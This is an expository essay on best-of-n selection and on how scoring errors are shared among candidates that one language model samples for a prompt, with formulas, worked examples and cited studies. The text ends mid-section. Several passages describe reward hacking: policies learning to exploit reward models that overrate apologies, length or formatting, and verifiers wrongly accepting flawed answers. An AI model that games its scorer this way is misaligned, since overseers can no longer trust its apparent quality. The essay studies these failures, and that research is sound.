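# Correlated Scoring Errors Among Candidates Sampled from One Language Model

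## Best-of-n selection and its predictions under independent errors

Best-of-n selection improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model generates n answers to the same prompt, a second system scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Developers use this method to apply extra computation to hard questions, and some train new models on the winning answers. The improvement depends on how closely the scores match the answers' actual quality. The usual formulas for it assume that scoring errors on different answers are independent. But answers from one model tend to share a format, a method and particular misconceptions, so a single weakness in the scoring can affect many of them.

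*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) illustrates best-of-n selection with a school arithmetic problem, which asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two different friends twice a week. The correct answer is 624, twelve pages a week for 52 weeks. In the illustration, one sampled answer gives 365, another gives 624, and a third opens with a chatty offer of help and gives 100. The scoring model ranks the 100 highest and the 624 lowest, so best-of-n returns 100. On GSM8K, a collection of such problems, selection by the paper's main scoring model gave 79.3% correct answers at the best pool size and 71.5% with a pool of 512.

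The *policy* is the language model together with its prompt and sampling settings. A *candidate* is one answer sampled from the policy, and the *pool* is the n candidates for one prompt. The *scorer* rates the candidates. It can be a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), a judge (a language model instructed to grade), or a rule-based verifier, such as a program that runs code against tests. Each candidate is sampled from the prompt alone, without reference to the others, so the candidates for a fixed prompt are statistically independent. Theorists therefore usually analyze one prompt at a time and then average over prompts, as in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026).

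### Score error, variance and correlation

A candidate's score is its true quality plus a *score error*:

score = true quality + score error

Let a correct answer to the letter problem have quality 1 and a wrong one quality 0. Suppose the scorer gave 0.9 to the answer 100, 0.6 to 365 and 0.4 to 624, the correct answer. The errors, score minus quality, are then +0.9, +0.6 and −0.6. Selection uses only the score, so a wrong answer with a large positive error can beat a correct one with a negative error. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, an error is a wrong verdict.

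The subtraction makes sense only if score and quality share a scale, and learned reward models do not provide one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on pairwise comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the fit unchanged. It is therefore easiest to measure both score and quality in standard deviations from their means. The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which has the same units as the quantity.

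*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means they lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. How well best-of-n works depends on the correlation between score and true quality across the candidates for a prompt.

*Intraclass correlation* measures how alike the score errors of two candidates for the same prompt are. Across many prompts with several candidates each, part of the variance in score errors lies between prompts, because the scorer rates every answer too high on one prompt and too low on another. The rest lies among the candidates within a prompt. The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share of the total variance. If the prompts' average errors have variance 3, and the candidates' errors scatter around those averages with variance 1, it is 3/4. This is also the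 correlation between the errors of two candidates drawn for the same randomly chosen prompt.

None of this contradicts the independence of the draws. An observer who does not know the prompt can infer from one candidate's large positive error that the scorer is probably in a generous mood, so to speak, and can then make a better guess at the other candidate's error. Once the prompt is fixed, its average error is fixed too, and the first error is no further help in predicting the second. (This holds as long as the scorer rates each candidate separately. A judge that reads the whole pool at once can make the errors depend on one another even for a fixed prompt.)

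### The largest of n draws

An *order statistic* is the value in a given position when n random draws are sorted from smallest to largest. Best-of-n selects the last order statistic, the maximum.

The winner's expected rank does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. Each candidate's score can be converted to its percentile among all the answers the policy could give to that prompt, and these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n of them fall below a level u with probability uⁿ, so the largest averages n/(n+1). With four candidates, the winner is on average at the 80th percentile. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses n/(n+1) as its theoretical curve and notes that ties can only lower it.

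Converting a percentile back into a score does require knowing the shape of the score distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) gives a general method, which is to average the score at each percentile u with weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. This weight concentrates near the top as n grows. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the average is the expected maximum m_n, which depends only on n. It has no simple closed form, but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral that defines it. The values below for n up to 32 come from a University of Washington table. The value for n = 64 comes from the approximation m_n ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

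| n | m_n | Added by the last doubling | √(2 ln n) | Winner's expected percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 67th |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.67 | 80th |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 2.04 | 89th |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 2.35 | 94th |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 2.63 | 97th |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 2.88 | 98th |

m_n grows slowly, reaching about one standard deviation with four candidates, two with 32, and three with around 450. The usual approximation, √(2 ln n), is right in the limit but always overestimates m_n. It is more than half a standard deviation too high in every row of the table, and the comparisons in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also show that it is useless for small samples. For pools of ordinary size, it is better to look up m_n.

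### Predicting the winner's score and quality

The expected score of the winner is the prompt's average score plus σ_S × m_n, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores for that prompt and m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The sampling procedure makes the scores independent, but the formula also requires that they be roughly normally distributed within the prompt and that σ_S be measured within the prompt. A standard deviation pooled across prompts also includes differences between prompts, which selection among answers to one prompt cannot exploit.

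The gain in true quality is only r times the gain in score, where r is the correlation between score and quality and both gains are measured in standard deviations. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* for score and quality that are jointly normal. In these units, each candidate's quality equals r times its score, plus a remainder that averages zero and is independent of all the scores. Selection uses only the scores, so the winner's remainder still averages zero. The winner's score averages m_n, so its quality averages r × m_n. In the original units of quality, the gain is r × σ_Q × m_n, where σ_Q is the standard deviation of quality within the prompt. A perfect scorer has r = 1 and gains σ_Q × m_n, which is the most any selection rule can achieve when quality is normal, as an appendix to *From Curiosity to Caution* notes. In simulations with 20,000 trials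 per setting, Reddy M and Karmakar found no deviation from the rule larger than 0.011 standard deviations.

If the score error is independent of quality, r follows from the variances of quality and error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this case as selection pressure that divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Let both variances equal 1. The score then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41, and r is 0.71. With 16 candidates, the winner's score rises by 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50, while its quality rises by 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25. The other 1.25 is the selected candidate's expected score error, called the *winner's optimism*. It makes up half of the apparent gain here, even though the scorer's errors average zero over all candidates.

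Because m_n grows so slowly, it takes many extra candidates to make up for a weaker scorer. To match a perfect scorer that chooses among n candidates, a scorer with correlation r needs a larger pool of n′ candidates, where r × m_n′ = m_n. At r = 0.5, matching a pool of four takes about 32 candidates, because m_32 is about 2.07 and half of that is about 1.03, the value of m_4. Approximating m_n as √(2 ln n) gives the simpler formula n′ = n^(1/r²), but this yields 256 candidates in the same example. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that, at r = 0.5, the formula overstates the number of candidates needed to match pools of up to 16 by as much as 24 times.

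These predictions depend most on the assumption of joint normality, under which expected quality rises linearly with the score, even at the extreme scores where the winners come from. Real scorers may not behave this way. If their errors have heavy tails, so that a few scores are far too high, expected quality at the top scores can fall below the line. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, the predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In an artificial program-writing task, a scorer with r of about 0.50 delivered only about 0.32 of the perfect scorer's value at n = 4,096. Language-model judges of ordinary coding problems, with r of only about 0.12, delivered 0.74 of it at n = 32, because they ranked the top candidates well although their scores fitted quality poorly overall. In every test, more faithful scorers still gained more from selection. The experiments are small,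 and I would not rely on the exact fractions, but they show that r × m_n is not a reliable forecast for a real scorer unless one first checks how expected quality changes with the score.

### Coverage and divergence

*Coverage* is the probability that the pool contains at least one correct candidate. If each candidate is correct with probability p, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

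Coverage is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which doesn't depend on the scorer or the normal curve. Best-of-n can't return a correct answer more often than this, and a scorer that never errs would reach this limit. With p = 0.2, eight candidates give 83% coverage. The formula is exact for a single prompt with its own p, but using a benchmark average for p can greatly overstate coverage. If half the prompts have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.2, but coverage with eight candidates is 49%.

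The last of the standard formulas concerns how far selection moves the output away from what the policy would ordinarily write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n the literature gives it as

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, or 1.84 for n = 16. The formula follows from the percentile argument. The percentile of an ordinary candidate has a flat density of 1, that of the winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of their ratio under the winner's distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n.

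That derivation holds only if every candidate has a distinct place in the ranking. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate when a pool rarely contains the same answer twice, as with long free text, and poor when answers repeat. Mroueh extended the bound to other measures of divergence in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). Ties have the same effect as repeats. If a verifier accepts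 a fraction a of all candidates and one of the accepted candidates is chosen at random, the divergence levels off at log(1/a) as the pool grows.

### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues gave the standard account of how true quality changes as the pool grows. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the measure of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its labels to act as scorers. As n increased, true quality rose and then fell. Their fitted curve is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL formula and α and β are constants for a given scorer. They chose this form using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for training data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either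 the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, but Sriraman and Block showed that with a well-chosen n it is optimal for win rate, which is how often its answer beats an ordinary one from the policy.

The rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve fits the normal model. For large pools, d grows like √(ln n) and m_n like √(2 ln n), so αd is nearly the same prediction as r × m_n in different units. The normal model does not explain the falling part, because under independent normal errors a larger pool can bring smaller and smaller improvements but never lowers the expected quality of the winner. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated the model's assumptions or something besides noise contributed, and they attributed most of the decline to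 selected answers that lay outside the range of the scorer's training data.

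## Why candidates from one model share scoring errors

Many score errors have identifiable causes, although the formulas above treat each error as random noise. One cause often affects many candidates in a pool, because a policy tends to answer a prompt in only a few ways and a scorer tends to give similar answers similar scores.

### The three parts of a score error

A score error is the sum of three parts:

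score error = prompt-wide error + family error + candidate-specific error

The *prompt-wide error* is the average error over all the answers the policy could give to a prompt, and every candidate for that prompt shares it. A *family* is a group of candidates that share a feature, such as a format, a method or a final answer. The *family error* is the family's average error minus the prompt-wide error, and the *candidate-specific error* is the rest of a candidate's error. Suppose a scorer overrates the answers to some prompt by 0.3 on average, and those written as bulleted lists by 0.5. If it overrates one particular list by 0.4, that list's prompt-wide, family and candidate-specific errors are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1.

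The split depends on which feature defines the families, since the same candidate belongs to one family by format and another by method. It also depends on the policy, because the averages are taken over that policy's answers. Changing the sampling settings can therefore move part of an error from one term to another even though the scorer stays the same.

### Where shared errors come from

A scorer can misread the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) includes an example in which a language model refused to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" A scorer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it treats the question as one about explosives and deducts 0.5 from any answer that gives instructions. If every candidate explains how to inflate a balloon, each has an error of −0.5, all of it prompt-wide. If instead a quarter of the policy's answers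 are refusals, which have no deduction, the average error is −0.375. The instructions then have a family error of −0.125, and the refusals have one of +0.375.

All candidates for a prompt also share any error in its answer key, but the effect depends on each candidate's final answer. The verifier rejects correct candidates, accepts any that match the wrong key, and rightly rejects the other wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as noisy labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check failed.

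Rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers because of their format. One problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5. The reference answer is 448/15625, and an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. The checker would reject every other candidate that gave the decimal, so this is a family error. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the paper's rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

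Which formats fail depends on the verifier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four implementations on the same rewritten reference answers, all guaranteed to keep their mathematical meaning, and the implementations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example of a correct formula that was rejected although it differs from the key only in its spacing. Rejections also vary with the type of problem. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one verifier accepted 92% of a model's correct answers on one data set and 78% on another.

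Candidates from one model share scoring errors because the model formats its answers in regular ways. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied pools of eight candidates, like those the training method GRPO scores together. Xin found substantial correlation among the verifier's errors, and argues that two answers to one prompt are far more likely to share a format than two arbitrary answers.

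Candidates from one model can repeat the same wrong method. Asked to solve x² = 3x, a model may divide both sides by x, which gives x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. The work looks sound, and a lenient judge may accept it. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a judge, gave credit for partially correct sets of solutions. A judge with that weakness could falsely accept every candidate that divided by x. When invalid reasoning reaches a correct final answer, whether accepting it is an error depends on the definition of quality. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) counts it as a false acceptance, but the verdict is right if quality means only the final answer.

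Learned reward models also overrate certain styles. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Reinforcement learning then taught the policy to apologize persistently, and the training collapsed. They list length, markdown formatting and emojis as other features that policies exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* represents reward as a sum over hidden factors, with each factor's strength in the response multiplied by a weight. If a factor's weight is too high, the model overrates every response with that factor, in proportion to the factor's strength.

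Some scoring errors affect only one candidate. In another example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the task was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The response miscopied the sum and left its answer boxes empty, yet the language-model judge accepted it. If no other candidate has this defect, the error is candidate-specific. Random variation in a judge's verdicts on identical text is also candidate-specific.

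### How post-training enlarges the families

*Post-training*, the tuning of a language model after its initial training on text, can narrow the range of answers that a policy gives. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) cites evidence that it makes a model's most common answer more likely. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt grew more alike late in reinforcement learning, and that the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. Xin cites a policy that used a single format in over 99% of its outputs under certain reward settings. Nearly all of that policy's candidates belong to the family that uses this format, so the family's average error is nearly the prompt-wide error.

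The narrowing may not extend to every feature. Xin also cites evidence that stronger policies write correct answers in more varied formats, which causes more false rejections, and takes this as a further reason to expect shared errors within a pool. But this argument holds only if the formats vary mainly between prompts, because variety among the answers to one prompt would make shared errors less likely.

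Post-training can also move a policy toward wrong answers that its verifier accepts. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer for each problem. They kept the verifier's false-acceptance rate fixed and varied how many problems had the same designated wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 0.128 of the probability that the network gave to accepted answers. After training, this share averaged 0.025 when each problem had a different wrong answer and 0.160 when all 64 had the same one. The second average is uncertain, since the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11. But at every learning rate for which training converged, the share was higher when more problems had the same wrong answer. This pattern disappeared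 when each problem had its own parameters.

### Resemblance inside the model

If flawed high-scoring responses form families, they should resemble one another. Huang, Xia and colleagues compared them using hidden states, the vectors a language model computes as it processes text. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They passed the responses through Llama 3 8B Instruct and averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

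The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The exploiting responses were therefore more like one another than like normal responses, though the normal ones were even more alike. In a separate comparison of 300 pairs of responses, pairs with more similar hidden states tended to receive closer scores.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Similar scores do not by themselves show similar errors, since two similar responses may also have similar quality. The exploiting responses came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, and such a policy tends to repeat whatever has earned high scores, so candidates in ordinary pools may resemble each other less.

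*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found a related pattern across 15 data sets and four language models. Responses that exploited the reward model, InfoRM, were outliers in its internal representation, far from the normal responses. InfoRM compresses this representation to keep mainly what predicts human preferences. In a standard reward model, outliers are not necessarily exploiting responses, according to an earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024). Outliers can also be far from one another, as well as from the normal responses. The comparison by Huang, Xia and colleagues is therefore more direct evidence that flawed responses form families.

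### Independent for a fixed prompt, correlated across prompts

These shared causes do not make the errors dependent once the prompt is fixed, as long as the policy generates each candidate separately and a fixed scorer rates each separately. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) relies on the same kind of independence for a comment and a summary that a language model writes about one forum post in two separate calls. The calls share only the model's weights, so their outputs are independent given the post and the model.

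Family errors are also independent across candidates once the failure rate for the prompt is known. Suppose every answer to a certain prompt is correct, but the policy writes 60% of them in a format that the verifier rejects. Someone who knows this expects the second candidate to fail with probability 0.6, whether or not the first one failed, so both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. One failure gives no new information about the other, even if both have the same cause.

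Now add a second prompt, for which the policy never uses the rejected format, and choose between the prompts at random. A candidate fails with probability 0.3. Two candidates for the chosen prompt both fail with probability 0.18, which is twice the 0.09 that independence would give. The correlation between their errors is

(0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43

The numerator is the *covariance* of the two errors, which measures how much they vary together. Here it equals the variance of the two prompts' failure rates, 0.6 and 0. In general, for a fixed scorer and separately sampled candidates, the covariance pooled across prompts equals the variance of the prompt-wide error. Family errors add nothing to the covariance for a randomly chosen pair, but they do affect comparisons between candidates from the same family, whose errors share both the prompt-wide part and the family part.

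Xin accordingly warns that a pooled correlation does not refute independence for a fixed prompt.

Correlation can also come from uncertainty about the scorer. In the theoretical model of *From Curiosity to Caution*, true reward is a linear function of a response's features. The scorer matches the true reward along some directions in feature space and may differ arbitrarily along the others. If the scorer is also linear, its error on a response is a weighted sum of the response's features along those other directions, where each weight is the scorer's weight minus the true reward's weight. Similar responses then have similar errors, even though the user does not know whether those errors are positive or negative.

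If the excess weights are treated as independent unknowns with mean zero and equal variance, the correlation between the errors of two responses is the cosine similarity of their features in the directions of disagreement. For example, suppose these features are apology and excessive length. A response with only an apology has features (1, 0), and a response with both has (1, 1), so their errors have a correlation of 0.71. A response that is only too long has features (0, 1), and its error is uncorrelated with that of the first. Learning that the scorer overrates the first response is therefore evidence that it overrates the second, but not evidence about the third. The correlation reflects the user's uncertainty about the scorer's weights, which are fixed. Anyone who knew them exactly could calculate every error directly.

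### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's theorem connects these two ways of describing the errors. It concerns *exchangeable* observations, whose joint probabilities do not depend on their order. The score errors of separately sampled candidates are exchangeable because the candidates are numbered arbitrarily.

According to the theorem, any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever has the same probabilities as a two-stage process. The first stage chooses a distribution at random, and the second draws every observation independently from it. The chosen distribution is hidden, but the observed distribution would approach it as the number of observations grew. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) gives the general form of the theorem, which covers numerical scores as well as right-or-wrong verdicts.

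In the two-prompt example, the first stage sets the failure rate to 0.6 or 0, and in the second stage each candidate fails independently at that rate. The failures are correlated only for an observer who doesn't know the rate. If the scorer's weaknesses are also unknown, the first stage includes the selection of both the prompt and those weaknesses. The process is the same in every case, but the correlation depends on how much the observer knows about the first stage.

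Separately sampled candidates therefore cannot have negatively correlated errors when the errors are pooled across prompts, because their covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative. This result requires that the sequence of candidates could continue forever. If exactly one of two answers is wrong every time, and their order does not matter, their errors have a correlation of −1, but no third answer could have the same relation to both. Separate sampling meets the requirement because the policy can always generate another candidate.

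The theorem guarantees that a hidden distribution exists but does not identify its cause. A high error rate on one prompt could come from a misread question, a faulty answer key or a format that the policy favors on that prompt. Xin, for example, did not try to separate the effects of prompt difficulty and a shared answer format.

### A test with repeated sessions

Bay and Yearick tested whether anything besides the problem links a model's attempts. They used a public log in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempted 500 MATH problems in five sessions. Each session made 256 attempts at every problem with the same sampling settings. If some sessions were better than others, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance. They therefore measured this variation and subtracted the amount expected from chance alone with 256 attempts.

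The remaining correlation of correctness within a problem was about 0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. The correlation pooled across problems was 0.401. Almost all of it came from differences in difficulty, as their formula shows:

pooled correlation = between-problem part + (1 − between-problem part) × within-problem part

With a between-problem part of 0.402, the formula gives 0.402, within 0.001 of the direct measurement. The same pattern appeared in logs of Llama 3 models that made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, where the pooled correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61.

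The confidence interval for the within-problem part excludes zero, so the sessions may have differed slightly. The difference would hardly matter in practice, because in a pool of 16, a correlation of 0.0007 increases the variance of the number of correct candidates by about 1%.

These figures measure correctness, not scorer error. The pooled value of about 0.40 arises because some problems are harder than others, and it would be there even if the scorer were perfect, so it cannot be used to estimate the correlation between score errors. The near-zero value is only indirectly relevant to that correlation. If the attempts are independent, so is any property that depends on one attempt at a time, including its error under a fixed scorer. But Bay and Yearick examined only correctness, in one small model at one sampling setting, so they could not have detected sessions that differed in style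 but not in correctness.

### Real dependence for a fixed prompt

Some methods of generating candidates make them dependent even when the prompt is fixed. One is to generate the beginning of an answer once and complete it several times. If the shared opening sets up the wrong equation, most of the completions are likely to contain the same mistake. Bay and Yearick note that attempts with a long shared opening are more alike than attempts that diverge early. The completions are independent given the prompt and the opening, but correlated given the prompt alone. In terms of de Finetti's theorem, the opening is part of the hidden first stage.

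*Beam search* creates a different kind of dependence. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each with possible next words, and keeps only the most probable results. Whether a partial answer is kept depends on the others, so the finished candidates are not independent draws from the policy. They also often share long openings.

Candidates are also dependent when a model writes several in a single response, because each new candidate follows the earlier ones in the text. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that samples language models wrote this way were not fully independent and often followed ordering patterns from the prompt. In one case, the model's reasoning included a plan to shuffle a list of 84 items, followed by a statement that it could not do so.

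This kind of dependence can also be negative. If the prompt asks for a different method each time, the next candidate is less likely to use a method that the previous one used. A scorer that overrates that method will then overrate fewer candidates than if they had been sampled separately.

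## Working out which shared errors change the choice

Best-of-n compares a candidate only with other candidates for the same prompt, so a shared error can change the choice only if it changes the differences between those candidates' scores.

### Why prompt-wide error cancels

Suppose two candidates have true qualities q₁ and q₂ and the same prompt-wide error b. Call the rest of their errors e₁ and e₂. The difference between their scores is

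(q₁ + b + e₁) − (q₂ + b + e₂) = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The prompt-wide error b cancels, so it doesn't affect which of the two scores is higher. The same is true of every pair in the pool, so the ranking doesn't change, and best-of-n returns the same candidate with its score shifted by b. If a scorer misreads the question about the balloon and deducts 0.5 from every candidate, the user still gets the same answer.

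Any other change that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling them all, also leaves the choice the same. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a scorer's error by drawing two answers from the policy and checking whether the scorer ranks them in order of true quality. This pairwise error can be zero even when the average squared error of the scores is arbitrarily large.

The cancellation fails if a shared error would push scores past the end of the scale. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10, and three answers deserve 7, 8 and 9. If the judge is too generous by three points, all three answers get 10. The errors are now 3, 2 and 1 instead of equal, and the choice among the answers is arbitrary.

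Training on pairwise comparisons does little to limit a reward model's prompt-wide error, because it determines only the differences between scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still have a large prompt-wide error that varies between prompts.

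### Where prompt-wide error returns

Prompt-wide error matters again when a system compares a score with something outside the pool. For example, a system might return the winner only if its score is above zero and otherwise abstain. Suppose all the policy's answers to a hard prompt are bad, and their scores are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. A single candidate has a 2.3% chance of scoring above zero, and the best of 16 has a 31% chance. A prompt-wide error of +1 raises these chances to 16% and 94%. The same candidate wins in either case, but the system now usually returns a bad answer when it should abstain.

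Larger pools can make this problem worse. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds that, on prompts where the policy rarely produces an acceptable answer, best-of-n accepts bad answers more often as the pool grows, until the pool is large enough to contain a good one. Each additional bad candidate either leaves the previous bad winner in place or replaces it with a higher-scoring one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step to convert scores into probabilities for safety checks and for routing requests between models. But a conversion based on the score alone can be right only on average. If a score of 2 means a good answer on one prompt and a bad one on another, the conversion gives both the same probability.

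Setting a separate threshold for each prompt to decide when to stop generating candidates avoids this difficulty. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) found that median rewards varied too much across 100 prompts for a fixed reward threshold to be adequate. They instead compare each candidate's reward with the 99th percentile of the rewards that the policy's answers to the same prompt would receive. The comparison uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so an error that shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount cancels. Their method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer candidates on average. However, if all the policy's answers to a prompt are bad, the one at the 99th percentile is bad too, so the method cannot be used to decide when to abstain.

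Comparisons across prompts have the same weakness as fixed thresholds. Suppose a developer wants to train a new model on the better of two winning answers to different prompts. The answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, and their prompt-wide errors are −0.1 and +0.3. With no other errors, they score 0.7 and 0.9, so the developer keeps the worse answer. Over many prompts, this kind of selection favors prompts whose answers the scorer scores too high.

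### Group means in reinforcement learning

Some training methods remove prompt-wide error by subtraction. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's mean. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A prompt-wide error b raises each score and the mean by b, so the advantages don't change. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which b does not affect either.

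A related method, RLOO, subtracts the mean score of the other answers in the group, and b cancels in the same way. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that RLOO's advantages equal GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation, multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the size of the group. In groups of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference between the scores, so only which answer scored higher matters, according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025).

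Subtracting the mean also removes any true quality that the answers share. *CoRPO* (2025) makes this criticism of GRPO, whose advantages measure an answer against the other answers in its group rather than against a standard of correctness. If every answer in a group is wrong but some score higher than others, training still makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Subtracting the group mean removes family error only if every answer in the group belongs to the family. Suppose a quarter of the answers have a format that the scorer overrates by 0.4. This raises the group mean by 0.1, so after the subtraction, each answer in that format is still scored 0.3 too high, and every other answer is scored 0.1 too low.

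### Equally correlated normal errors

The cancellation also determines how correlation affects the winner's optimism. Take n candidates of equal quality whose score errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every two errors have the same correlation ρ, which is at least 0. Each error can be written as

error of candidate i = √ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The variance is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Two candidates have only Z₀ in common, so their covariance is ρ, as required.

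Since Z₀ is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the largest Zᵢ wins. The largest error is √ρ × Z₀ plus √(1 − ρ) times the largest Zᵢ. Z₀ averages zero, and the largest of n independent standard normal variables averages m_n, so

expected largest error = √(1 − ρ) × m_n

With 16 candidates, this is 1.77 at ρ = 0, 1.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.56 at ρ = 0.9.

For separately sampled candidates, ρ is the error correlation pooled across prompts, and Z₀ represents the error shared by all candidates for a prompt. Within a prompt, only the independent parts of the errors vary, with variance 1 − ρ. The ordinary formula for independent errors is therefore correct with the within-prompt standard deviation, √(1 − ρ), rather than the pooled standard deviation, 1.

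Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, proved a more general result for studies that estimate many effects at once, such as the activity of thousands of genes. Normal errors with variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair produce the same selection bias as independent normal errors with variance 1 − ρ, whatever the true effects are. If the true effects are equal, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be without correlation.

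Correlation can reduce the bias by a much larger factor when the candidates' true values differ than when they are equal. Suppose one of two candidates is better by 2, and the errors have variance 1. The winner's expected error is 0.21 if the errors are independent and 0.05 if their correlation is 0.5, about a quarter as much. For two equally good candidates, the same correlation reduces the expected error only from 0.56 to 0.40, a factor of √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.71. When the candidates differ, removing the common part of the error not only makes each remaining error smaller but also makes the worse candidate much less likely to win.

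Tan and colleagues also considered effects that fall into two well-separated clusters. As the clusters move apart, the bias at the top comes to depend only on the errors within the top cluster. In best-of-n, errors that distinguish the leading candidates therefore matter a great deal, while errors shared by very bad candidates have little effect.

### Splitting quality and error

True quality also has a part that all candidates for a prompt share, because some prompts are easier than others. Let quality and score error each be normal with total variance 1, and independent of each other. Let ρ_Q be the correlation between the qualities of two candidates for the same prompt, and ρ_E the correlation between their errors. Within a prompt, quality then has variance 1 − ρ_Q, and error has variance 1 − ρ_E. The variance of the score within a prompt is their sum,

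w = (1 − ρ_Q) + (1 − ρ_E)

The winner's score exceeds the prompt's average by √w × m_n on average. As in the case without correlation, this gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

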